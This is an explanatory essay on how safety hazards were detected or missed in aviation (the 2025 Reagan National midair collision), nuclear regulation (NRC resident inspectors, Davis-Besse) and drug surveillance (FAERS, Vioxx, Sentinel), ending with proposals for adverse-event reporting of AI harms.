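On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River, and the jet was about to land on runway 33.

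The charts alone showed that a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal path to runway 33. Controllers relied heavily on helicopter pilots to spot airplanes and stay clear. That night the helicopter was at about 278 feet, and its crew said twice that they could see the jet.

The NTSB's final report lists what various organisations had already recorded near the airport.

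| Source | Period | Events involving airplanes and helicopters | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data on commercial flights | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 passes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA and ASIAS |
| Airlines' flight recorders | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 cockpit traffic warnings | Each airline for its own flights, and ASIAS |
| Pilots' reports to airline programmes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls | Airlines and ASIAS |
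| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 reports of close calls | FAA and ASIAS |
| Voluntary reports to NASA | 1988 to 2024 | 33 reports of close calls | Anyone |

Analysts found the 15,214 encounters among 944,179 flights, or about one in every 62 flights. Many were probably routine, so the total is less alarming than it sounds. The 85 encounters in which the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically are more worrying. These happened about twice a month, or once in every 11,000 flights, and the airplane was arriving in every case.

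The FAA had software that looked for dangerous encounters, scored them by distance and closing speed, and sent the riskiest to human reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it sent 874 encounters from the Washington area, and the reviewers classified none as a near midair collision, according to Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The reviewers mostly asked whether anyone had broken a rule. This was probably the wrong question, because a close pass could be within the rules if the helicopter pilot had agreed to stay clear by sight. The reviewers also did not normally look up voluntary reports, in which pilots and controllers described the same danger.

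A more familiar statistic was misleading. When a collision is close, an airliner's warning system tells the pilots to climb or descend, and Reagan National had fewer of these instructions than average (13.9 per 10,000 flights, against 21.7 nationally). But the system does not give them to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, and airplanes approaching runway 33 crossed the helicopter route below that height. ASIAS did identify some risk farther out, near two bridges. The warning system's milder warnings continue at lower heights, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save them in their flight data.

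Other organisations had even less information. PSA had no access to the FAA's radar measurements. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often its crews flew too high. Of 523 helicopter flights along the northern part of Route 4 over 13 months, 49% exceeded the height limit at least once. Helicopter operators mostly did not know that they were setting off warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

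Some controllers had understood the danger for years. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group from the airport's tower proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. Managers did not adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The group also proposed marking "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its chart specifications reserved hotspots for ground movements. Homendy reported that investigators found no evidence of the annual route reviews that FAA rules required.

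The FAA held the data, and some of its employees had found the hazard, but the agency as a whole had not recognized it. To detect it from the data, somebody had to count close encounters at each location, decide how close was too close, and take the results to a person who could move the route. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. Even after the crash, early estimates of the number of close encounters conflicted, and the NTSB set up a group to resolve the differences (Price, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). The detection lag was more than 11 years, counted from the 2013 near collision. An AI developer that stores every conversation could similarly miss a particular harm if nobody has the job of looking for it.

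The danger was harder to recognize at the time than it looks in hindsight. Without comparable figures from other airports, an analyst could not have been sure that two very close passes a month was unusual. A live alert also sounded in the control tower about 20 seconds before the collision, and the controller asked the helicopter crew again whether they could see the jet. But researchers estimate that 81 to 87% of these alerts are a nuisance, and they look the same whether the danger is slight or severe.

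Still, the analysis was quick once the crash prompted it. On 11 March 2025, six weeks later, the NTSB called the separation between Route 4 and runway 33 an "intolerable risk" and urged the FAA to close the route whenever that runway was in use. Three days later, the FAA removed that section of the route from its charts altogether. The NTSB has since recommended a standard definition of a close encounter and a public database of them, and the FAA has used its radar data to look for similar conflicts between helicopters and airplanes across the country.

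## Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two inspectors permanently at every operating nuclear power plant. These resident inspectors can enter the control room at any time, without an incident or complaint to justify it. Even so, in March 2002 the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid. The corrosion had gone on for at least four years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

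### What residents do

According to the NRC, a resident might spend an ordinary day reading the operators' logbook, watching a test or repair of important equipment, and asking employees whether they have any safety concerns. Residents also check whether the company has fixed the problems listed in the plant's own records. If something goes wrong, they make the agency's first assessment. In 2022 the NRC had about 150 residents, including some at fuel factories and reactors under construction.

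Residents can go anywhere in the plant without an escort, but they have no authority to run it. If they find a significant safety problem, they tell the operators and their own managers. The NRC itself can fine a company or suspend its licence. By 2004 it had ordered only one operating plant to shut down. That was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, in 1987, after the NRC found control-room staff asleep.

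Plants must also report certain events to the NRC themselves. Federal rules have long required them to telephone within one, four or eight hours, depending on the kind of event, and to send a written report on many of these events within 60 days. The reports can cover only what the plant has noticed. Residents review the written reports, and NRC (1990) lists this among their routine work at Davis-Besse.

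### The 1974 trial and the auditors' doubts

Before there were residents, NRC inspectors travelled to plants from five regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, so they relied heavily on the companies' documents. In June 1974 the NRC's predecessor began a trial in which two inspectors moved close to the plants and covered four sites between them. The trial ran until October 1976, and the NRC assigned 20 residents in 1978. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the NRC sped up the programme and had residents at every operating site by 1981 (Lochbaum 2014, *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*).

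GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in the middle of this expansion. *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) supported the idea, but GAO worried that residents would lose their objectivity. An inspector who knows most of the staff by first name may come to feel part of the plant and take criticism of it personally. Under the NRC's code of conduct, which was meant to prevent this, inspectors had to be careful about which clubs their spouses joined and whom their children befriended. This was awkward in towns where the plant's employees might be the only people with similar interests. GAO thought the rules could make recruiting harder but considered them necessary.

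Sending more than one inspector to a plant was one safeguard, because GAO thought an inspector working alone would find it hardest to stay objective. The NRC now also limits residents to seven years at any one plant, discourages them from socialising with plant employees, and requires them to disclose existing relationships. Regional inspectors, who do not work at the plant every day, provide another check. The seven-year limit is a compromise, because inspectors who stay longer know the equipment better but may find it harder to stay objective as they get to know the people.

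It is hard to tell whether these measures work. In 1979 NRC officials told GAO that residents were citing plants for fewer violations than expected. One inspector had reported 14 in a year and another only two. One official suspected that residents were losing their objectivity, while another thought they might be passing violations on to their regional colleagues. GAO could not say what a high or low number meant, because the NRC had never set measurable goals for its inspections. The NRC had created a team partly to check inspectors' objectivity, but in about two years it had evaluated only five sites, none of which had a resident.

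GAO also concluded that, as long as residents only observed and reported, plants did not need inspectors around the clock, which would have taken five or six people per plant. Residents normally worked from 8:00 to 4:30, when the plant did most of its maintenance and testing, and they lived close enough to arrive within minutes of an accident. This reasoning is convincing for accidents, which set off alarms, but less so for bad habits on the night shift, which residents could only spot-check.

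The auditors were more concerned about how residents spent their time. Clerical work took up 20 to 25% of it on average. Some residents spent six to eight hours a week collecting their mail from a distant town, because the NRC feared that a plant might tamper with it. Residents received seven days of training on a reactor simulator, while trainee reactor operators normally received two to three months. Several residents complained that they had so many prescribed checks that they could not follow up their own suspicions.

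### How the Reactor Oversight Process decides who gets more inspection

Since 2000 the NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process to decide how closely to inspect each plant. It replaced a grading scheme that critics had found inconsistent and subjective, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). Every plant receives baseline inspections, however well it performs. Residents carry out some, and specialists from the regional offices carry out the rest. The inspections cover seven areas, including preventing accidents, keeping safety equipment ready, protecting workers from radiation, and guarding against sabotage.

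Companies supply the rest of the evidence by reporting performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns and the amount of coolant leaking from the reactor system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* counts 17 of these indicators.

When inspectors find that a company has fallen short, they first decide whether the problem is "more than minor". If it is, they rate its effect on safety by colour. Green means very low significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high, according to Power Magazine. The performance indicators use the same colours.

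Every quarter the NRC uses the colours to place each reactor in one of five columns. A reactor with nothing worse than green stays in column 1 and receives only the baseline inspections. The regional office inspects reactors in columns 2 and 3 more closely, and the agency's headquarters becomes involved in column 4 and in column 5, which is for unacceptable performance (Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024)). A single white result moves a reactor out of column 1. For example, the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* shows Salem 2 in column 2 because of one white indicator from the second quarter of 2016, which led to an extra inspection.

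These rules make it harder for inspectors to go easy on managers they like, or for the agency to ignore a bad result. But they apply only once somebody has recognised a problem as significant. If an inspector wrongly treats a symptom as minor, the plant stays green and gets no extra attention.

### Hours and cost

Even with inspectors permanently on site, the NRC sees only a sample of what happens at a plant. In 2000, the baseline programme required about 2,165 hours of inspection per site each year. King puts the figure before the 2026 cuts at 2,012 hours for a site with two reactors of the most common type, which is 23% of the 8,760 hours in a year. *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the total falls to 1,245 hours under the staff's plan, or 14% of the year.

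These percentages are only a rough guide to coverage. Two people inspecting together for an hour count as two hours, so inspectors are at work for less of the year than the totals suggest. But residents may also notice things during time at the plant that does not count as baseline inspection.

Plants typically write several hundred reports a month about conditions that need attention, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). If a plant writes 300 a month, inspectors who did nothing but read them would have about 34 minutes for each report with 2,012 hours a year, or about 21 minutes with 1,245 hours. In practice, they have to choose a few and leave the rest to the company.

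The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) raised the hourly rate that plants pay for inspection from $318 to $337. At the new rate, 2,012 hours of inspection cost about $678,000 per site each year, and 1,245 hours cost about $420,000.

The federal billing rule, eCFR's *§ 170.12 Payment of fees*, requires a plant to pay for all the time its resident inspectors are on duty, except for work they do for other sites. The plant also pays for the time other inspectors spend preparing and writing up their inspections. The NRC estimates that an employee spends 1,481 hours a year on the agency's direct work. Two residents would cost a plant about $1 million a year for those hours, not counting training, office work and visits by regional inspectors. Plants also pay an annual fee of about $5.6 million per reactor towards the rest of the NRC's budget.

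Plants will keep their two resident inspectors, so the 38% cut in baseline inspection hours will reduce their inspection bills by less than 38%. Most of the saving has to come from visiting inspectors.

### Davis-Besse

The water that cools the Davis-Besse reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The reactor's steel lid is about six inches thick and has 69 tubes passing through it. Some of the tubes cracked, water leaked out, and the acid ate into the steel. On 7 March 2002 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still contained the pressurised water there, and the lining had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another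 2 to 13 months.

The residents knew about several symptoms, which GAO pieced together afterwards.

| Symptom | Earlier level | Level from 1998 | Why nobody pursued it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant leaking from an unknown source | At most about 0.06 gallons a minute | Up to 0.8, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 | The NRC allowed up to 1 gallon a minute |
| Boric acid in the air coolers | Coolers seldom needed cleaning | 28 cleanings between late 1998 and May 2001 | FirstEnergy made cleaning a routine task |
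| Boric acid and rust in the radiation monitors | New filters about once a month | Monitors clogged hundreds of times by 2002 | NRC inspectors thought FirstEnergy was working hard to find the cause |

A FirstEnergy official said that during a shutdown in 2000 he showed one of the residents a report with pictures of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The resident did not remember seeing it, but told GAO that the pictures would not have seemed significant at the time. The other resident did not remember the report either, but said it was quite possible that he had read it, and that he would then have concluded that FirstEnergy would deal with the matter before restarting the reactor, because it had a plan to clean the lid. FirstEnergy did not finish the cleaning, although its records indicated that it had.

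The residents did not know that rust and acid could mean the lid was corroding, although the NRC had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and two plants had found serious corrosion on their reactor lids in 1987. The regional inspector who oversaw the examination of the Davis-Besse lid in 2000 had not heard of the NRC's warnings about boric acid either. Staff also did not report the symptoms to a specialist who might have understood them, because they did not routinely pass on information they considered unimportant.

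The regional office was also short-staffed. For two long periods between 1997 and 2000 it had no senior engineer assigned to Davis-Besse, and it was sending inspectors to plants that seemed to have more problems. Davis-Besse was considered a good performer, so managers asked fewer questions about it.

The new oversight process gave Davis-Besse only green ratings from its start in 2000 until the discovery. The leak that caused the damage was probably about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the NRC's limit for unidentified leakage. The persistent rise in leakage was a better clue than the amount, especially alongside the rust. But the NRC had decided in 2000 that inspection reports should leave out minor issues, and the reports stopped mentioning the leakage. In the same year, the NRC dropped its procedure for inspecting plants' corrosion-control programmes because inspectors had rarely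 found time to use it.

A discovery at another plant eventually exposed the problem. In spring 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around its tubes, and in August the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down sooner, but officials believed they needed proof of a leak, which nobody could get without shutting it down. The two sides agreed to shut it down in mid-February. The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years after it began, and for more than three and a half years after leakage first rose sharply.

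NRC (2004) objected that GAO's account was not balanced, arguing that the agency has to rely on companies for the complete and accurate information the law requires them to give. That is a fair point about the cleaning records. But GAO replied that the NRC should not depend too heavily on this duty, and the agency's inspectors already knew about the main symptoms.

Davis-Besse does not look like the kind of capture that GAO feared in 1979. GAO did not blame friendships between the residents and the plant's staff, and regional officials who did not work at the plant missed the problem too. Moving the residents elsewhere sooner would have done little good if their replacements had not known what the rust meant either. But the inspectors did trust a company with a good reputation to deal with its own problems, and an inspector at an AI company could easily do the same. Better access to specialists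 would probably have helped more than stricter rules about socialising. Access was still a weak point years later. In a 2014 survey of residents that Lochbaum cites, only 53% said they could easily find the right person at headquarters for technical help.

The shutdown and repairs cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, including the cost of replacement electricity. At the 2026 rate, and ignoring inflation, that amount would pay for more than 900 years of baseline inspections at one site. Inspection is therefore cheap if it prevents even one such failure, although the inspections at Davis-Besse did not prevent this one.

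### The cut in inspection hours in 2026

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to scale back its inspection programme. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives a 38% reduction in baseline inspection hours, which includes changes made in 2025 and changes to security inspections that the agency had only proposed at that point. Inspectors will examine fewer samples and do some inspections remotely, and regional teams will make fewer or smaller visits. The chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes would "right-size our oversight program" (NRC (2026)).

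King argues that the cut is justified because plants have become safer while inspection hours have hardly changed. The number of events each year that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at about half the rate of 2000 to 2004, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings worse than green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before, and the number of indicators worse than green has fallen by 86%. Over the whole period, baseline inspection hours fell by only 7%.

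The fall in emergency shutdowns is good evidence that plants run better, because shutdowns happen whether or not an inspector is watching. The fall in findings is weaker evidence, because findings depend partly on what inspectors look for and how they classify it. King acknowledges that a change in the thresholds for security findings explains some of the decline. The trends don't show how much inspection a plant needs, because plants improved while the NRC was inspecting them for about 2,000 hours a year or more. King also concedes that nobody can calculate the right number of hours from these figures.

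Commissioner Bradley Crowell voted for the plan but disputed the claim that hours had stayed level. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, he points out that they rose to nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012. A programme of 1,245 hours is about 48% below that peak.

Crowell worried more specifically about the threshold for a "more than minor" problem, which the NRC is also changing. Plants must still correct minor problems, but an unknown share of the problems that inspectors used to publish will now appear only in the company's own records. The staff had also proposed abolishing a team inspection that checks whether plants find and fix their own problems, arguing that it had produced no finding worse than green in ten years. An NRC employee who disagreed with the plan warned that the two changes together could let problems grow unnoticed. At Davis-Besse, the company's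 system for correcting problems had failed, and inspectors had left the symptoms out of their reports because they seemed minor.

At least three commissioners wanted to keep a smaller version of the team inspection every three years. One of them, Douglas Weaver, otherwise supported the cut because it removes duplicate work, and noted that the NRC could adjust the programme again if safety declined significantly (Weaver, in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). But the NRC would first have to notice the decline. Crowell asked for a first review of the new threshold by the end of 2027. A review that early might reveal confusion among inspectors, but it could easily miss a problem that develops as slowly as the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

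The NRC had about 500 fewer employees in June 2026 than in July 2024, mostly because of voluntary retirements, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*. Seven resident inspector offices fell below 90% of their intended staffing in 2025, though this was better than in previous years (Aird 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*). The agency also rated itself red on the completion of its baseline inspections that year, which Aird attributes to the government shutdown.

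Having fewer inspections to do might help an agency with fewer staff do each one properly. But the NRC also expects many applications for new reactors, and Weaver and Nieh want regional inspectors to learn new skills so they can help with licensing. Crowell recalled that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and giving too little attention to those already running.

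In September 2026 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur sent the NRC 17 requests for information about its wider reforms, which also affect radiation limits and many other rules (Senate Appropriations Committee (2026)). They asked for the internal objections staff had filed and a list of any inspections the agency had postponed or narrowed to free staff to work on the reforms. They also asked how the NRC would detect unintended harm to safety, and how far a plant's performance would have to decline before the NRC restored a requirement it had removed.

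## Adverse-event reports for drugs, and their use for AI

Drug regulators cannot watch patients the way a resident inspector watches a reactor, so they rely heavily on adverse-event surveillance, which means searching reports of suspected harm for patterns. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives about two million reports a year on drugs and related products. The method works well for rare and striking reactions, but it was poorly suited to the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), which probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks and sudden deaths. The FDA has since built a second system that searches health records directly. Researchers have proposed similar reports and statistics for AI.

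### From the patient to the database

US law does not require patients or doctors to report adverse drug reactions. They can send the FDA a form through its MedWatch programme or tell the manufacturer, which must pass the report on. The manufacturer has 15 days to do so if the reaction is both serious and unexpected (missing from the drug's label), and can send most other reports in periodic batches. About 95% of reports arrive through manufacturers, according to *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*, a set of training slides (De, 2018).

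The FDA codes each reaction with a term from a standard medical dictionary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same event. But some reports are duplicates, and nobody has to confirm medically that the event happened. *FDA Drug Topics*, a later set of slides by De, also lists reports that date the reaction before the treatment, and brand names that cover products with different active ingredients.

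FDA staff search the database routinely and investigate when they find a signal. They may then change the label, warn the public, require the manufacturer to run a study or, rarely, ask it to withdraw the drug. FDA's *Drug Safety Priorities Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) gives the example of nirsevimab, a drug that protects against a respiratory virus. Reports showed that patients were getting the wrong dose, so staff began reviewing new reports on it monthly in the drug database and weekly in the vaccine database. The agency also publishes a quarterly list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, and cautions that listing a drug does not mean it has concluded that the drug carries the risk.

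On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is to replace seven databases for drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. Those databases took in about six million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 a report, not counting what manufacturers spend on preparing them. NASA's aviation system spent ten times as much per report in 1999, but two analysts read every one. The FDA expects AEMS to save about $120 million over five years, and now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the new system did not change what companies have to submit. AEMS may therefore make signals easier to find, but it won't by itself bring in missing reports.

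*Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Lakhan, 2026) uses drug figures downloaded on the day the system launched. The database held 32,815,201 reports, including 2,081,379 received in 2025, though the count for that year was still incomplete. Reports of deaths made up 8.8% of the total. The patient's age was missing from 38.5% of reports and sex from 12.4%.

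### The proportional reporting ratio

With thousands of new reports a day, regulators need a way to decide which combinations of drug and reaction to examine more closely. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, used the United Kingdom's database to develop a simple method, the proportional reporting ratio. Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004) define the ratio as the proportion of a drug's reports that mention a given event, divided by the same proportion for all or several other drugs.

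Suppose the database holds 1,000 reports on a drug, 20 of which mention liver failure, and 1,000,000 reports on all other drugs, 1,000 of which mention it. The proportion of reports that mention liver failure is 20/1,000 = 0.02 for this drug and 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001 for all other drugs, so the ratio is 0.02/0.001 = 20.

A high ratio based on very few reports could be due to chance, so regulators also set a minimum number of reports. One rule, in a study listed by EMA, the European Union's drug regulator, requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. In the example, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/20 − 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 − 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.22, which gives an interval from about 13 to 31, so the drug easily meets both conditions. It would also meet them with only three liver failures among 150 reports, because the ratio would still be 20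 and the lower limit would be about 6.5. The method therefore suits events that rarely appear in reports on other drugs, since a few cases are enough to stand out.

Most signals turn out to be nothing new. Evans and colleagues found 481 signals in reports from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the disease the drug was meant to treat. The remaining 17%, a manageable 80 or so, needed more investigation. The 70% is mildly reassuring, since a method that failed to find known reactions would be unlikely to find unknown ones.

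### Why a signal is not a risk

The ratio does not show how many people took the drug. If 10,000 people took the drug in the example, the 20 reports amount to one liver failure for every 500 patients. If ten million took it, they amount to one for every 500,000, but the ratio is still 20. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs the rate, which the database cannot supply.

One advantage of leaving exposure out is that the ratio stays the same even if patients and doctors report only one reaction in 20, as long as they do so equally for every drug and every event. But they do not report equally. De lists media attention, lawsuits and the length of time a drug has been on sale among the things that change reporting. Suppose a newspaper story about the drug prompts 40 more people to report liver failures that would otherwise have gone unreported. The drug now has 60 liver failures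 among 1,040 reports, and the ratio rises from 20 to about 58, although the drug is no more dangerous than before.

Publicity can also hide a signal. If lawyers gather 1,000 reports that the same drug causes rashes, the 20 liver failures are then 20 of 2,000 reports, and the ratio falls to 10. Something similar may affect the heartburn drug Zantac, which Lakhan found in 356,186 reports. The FDA had its active ingredient, ranitidine, taken off the US market in 2020 because of a contaminant that may cause cancer, and many lawsuits followed.

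### How many reactions go unreported

The best-known estimate of how many adverse drug reactions go unreported comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In these studies, researchers looked intensively for drug reactions, for example in hospitals or general practices, and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

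Serious reactions were somewhat more likely to be reported, but not in every setting. In general practice, five studies put under-reporting at 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more severe ones. In hospitals, under-reporting of severe reactions was still 95%. Across nineteen studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, median under-reporting was 85%.

These studies are now more than 20 years old, and online forms have since made reporting easier. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives more recent figures, which vary widely. One Australian hospital centre had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions, whereas an older Canadian study found that the national system had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening reaction that makes the skin peel off in sheets. Doctors are unlikely to have missed such a visible condition.

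The spread in under-reporting rates matters as much as the median. Across the middle half of the studies, rates range from 82% to 98%, so 1,000 reports could represent anywhere from about 5,600 to 50,000 reactions. Even within that range, an analyst who multiplied reports by a standard factor could be wrong by a factor of nine.

### Rofecoxib

A report begins when somebody suspects the drug. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that many signals start with a clinician who thinks an event might be worth reporting. A doctor is likely to suspect a new drug if a healthy 30-year-old's liver fails, but will probably blame age, weight or smoking if a 65-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack. De therefore warns that the FDA's reports are less useful for events that are already common.

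If a drug raises the yearly rate of heart attacks from 10 in 1,000 patients to 15 in 1,000, it causes 5,000 extra heart attacks a year among a million patients. But a doctor with 100 patients on the drug would expect 1.5 heart attacks a year instead of one, a difference too small to notice.

The FDA approved rofecoxib, a drug of this kind, in May 1999 as a painkiller that was gentler on the stomach, and its manufacturer, Merck, promoted it heavily. In November 2000 Merck's researchers published a trial of about 8,000 patients that compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen. In the trial, 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, but there was no placebo group to test this claim. The FDA added the finding to the label in April 2002.

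The answer came from a trial that Merck was running to see whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. The trial had about 2,600 participants and this time compared the drug with a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in 46 people on the drug and 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004, five years and four months after its approval.

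In *The Lancet* in 2005, David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. They had studied the records of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan, and found a higher risk among people taking rofecoxib than among those taking a similar drug. They estimated the national total by multiplying relative risks from trials by the amount of use. Even if that total is several times too high, the drug caused many thousands of extra cases.

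Slow detection explains only part of the delay. Merck and the FDA had a strong warning by late 2000, but the drug stayed on the market for nearly four more years. As with the Boeing 737 MAX, the organisations that could have acted accepted the more comfortable explanation of ambiguous evidence. Slow detection still contributed, because the health plan's records contained relevant information while the drug was on sale, and the FDA had no standing arrangement for searching such records nationally.

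### How Sentinel searches health records

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build such a system and have it cover 100 million people by July 2012. The agency began with a pilot, and the full version, called Sentinel, has operated since 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but convert them to a common format. When the FDA has a question, Sentinel's coordinating centre writes one program and sends it to each organisation. They run it behind their own firewalls and return summary counts, so patients' full records do not have to leave the organisations that hold them.

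For a drug like rofecoxib, the program would find people who had just started taking it and people who had just started a similar painkiller. It would count the heart attacks in each group, divide by the time the group spent on its drug to get a rate, and adjust for differences such as age and earlier illness. This method doesn't require anyone to have suspected the drug.

The pilot soon helped the FDA check reports about the blood thinner dabigatran (Pradaxa). After the drug went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many more reports of serious bleeding for it than for warfarin, the standard treatment. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had little reason to report another case. In 2012 the FDA announced that, in health records, new users of dabigatran did not appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. A larger study of Medicare patients in 2014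 found that those taking dabigatran had more bleeding in the stomach and gut than those taking warfarin, but less in the brain, and fewer of them died. The reports had pointed to a real side effect but gave a false idea of how the two drugs compared.

Sentinel's biggest advantage is its coverage, which includes hospital visits that nobody thought to connect with a drug. It still misses people without insurance, medicines bought without a prescription, and symptoms that never lead to a bill. It is also less reliable for harms that billing codes describe badly.

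Sentinel's speed is harder to judge. Insurance claims take months to settle, so it is slower than a doctor reporting a problem by telephone. Brown, Kulldorff and colleagues tested the general approach in 2007 by replaying old records from nine health plans as if they were arriving live. Their method detected four of five known drug reactions, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and raised no false alarm on two harmless combinations. For a drug launched in May 1999, even a 39-month delay would have meant a warning by August 2002. A system covering far more people should be faster, because it would accumulate cases sooner.

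Sentinel has high fixed costs because it requires negotiating with every insurer, keeping the records in the common format and paying statisticians. Once it exists, using it to study another question costs much less than running a new trial, which has to recruit patients. However, it is best at testing suspicions that people have already raised, and adverse-event reports remain an important source of those.

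### Reports on AI-enabled medical devices

Some AI products already fall under this kind of surveillance. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans, and manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. (The FDA planned to move these reports into AEMS by the end of May 2026.)

Adverse-event reports have so far provided little information about AI-enabled devices. Handley and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2024) read 429 reports and judged that AI might have contributed to the event in 108 (25%). Another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. Babic and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) found only 943 reports for the AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023, and a handful of products accounted for nearly all of them.

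The report counts don't show that the other devices are safe. If an AI tool misses a tumour, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later without anyone checking what the software marked on the old scan. The report forms were also designed for physical devices that break, and they have no good place to record that a tool performs worse on one hospital's scanners or has become less accurate since an update. The FDA also doesn't know how many scans each product reads, so it cannot convert the counts into rates.

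Recalls are more informative than adverse-event reports because a manufacturer has to find a fault and correct it. Lee and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices, or about 6%. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. These early faults suggest that the checks before release were weak. But a recall depends on somebody noticing the fault, so 6% is best read as a minimum for the share of devices with faults.

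### Proposals for reporting AI harms

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose an adverse-event system for AI in general. Whoever designs one has to settle six things:

- which events people must or may report;
- what information a report contains and how they send it;
- who reports;
- how quickly;
- who receives the information and what they do with it;
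- which penalties and protections encourage people to comply.

They recommend requiring reports only for narrowly defined, severe events, at least at first, and collecting all other reports voluntarily. Like Wei and Heim, they worry that a broad or vague duty would backfire. They also think a government with little money could realistically run a reporting system. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, and licensing or auditing would need far more staff at the outset.

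The "unknown unknowns" in the title of Gailmard and colleagues' paper, the harms that nobody has thought of, are difficult to cover. A regulator cannot define such harms narrowly in advance, so the first reports of them would have to come through the voluntary part of the system, which doctors mostly neglect in drug reporting. Gailmard and colleagues recognise that reporting has to be in the reporter's interest but, as with SAFE, it is not obvious what a developer would gain from volunteering.

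*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports from the public instead. People affected by a particular AI system would report bad experiences with it, an administrator would combine the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and certain patterns would lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, a business customer or an outside body. For example, a hospital might collect doctors' complaints about software that writes up appointments and find that it tends to get medicines wrong when patients must take them on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors and tell the supplier.

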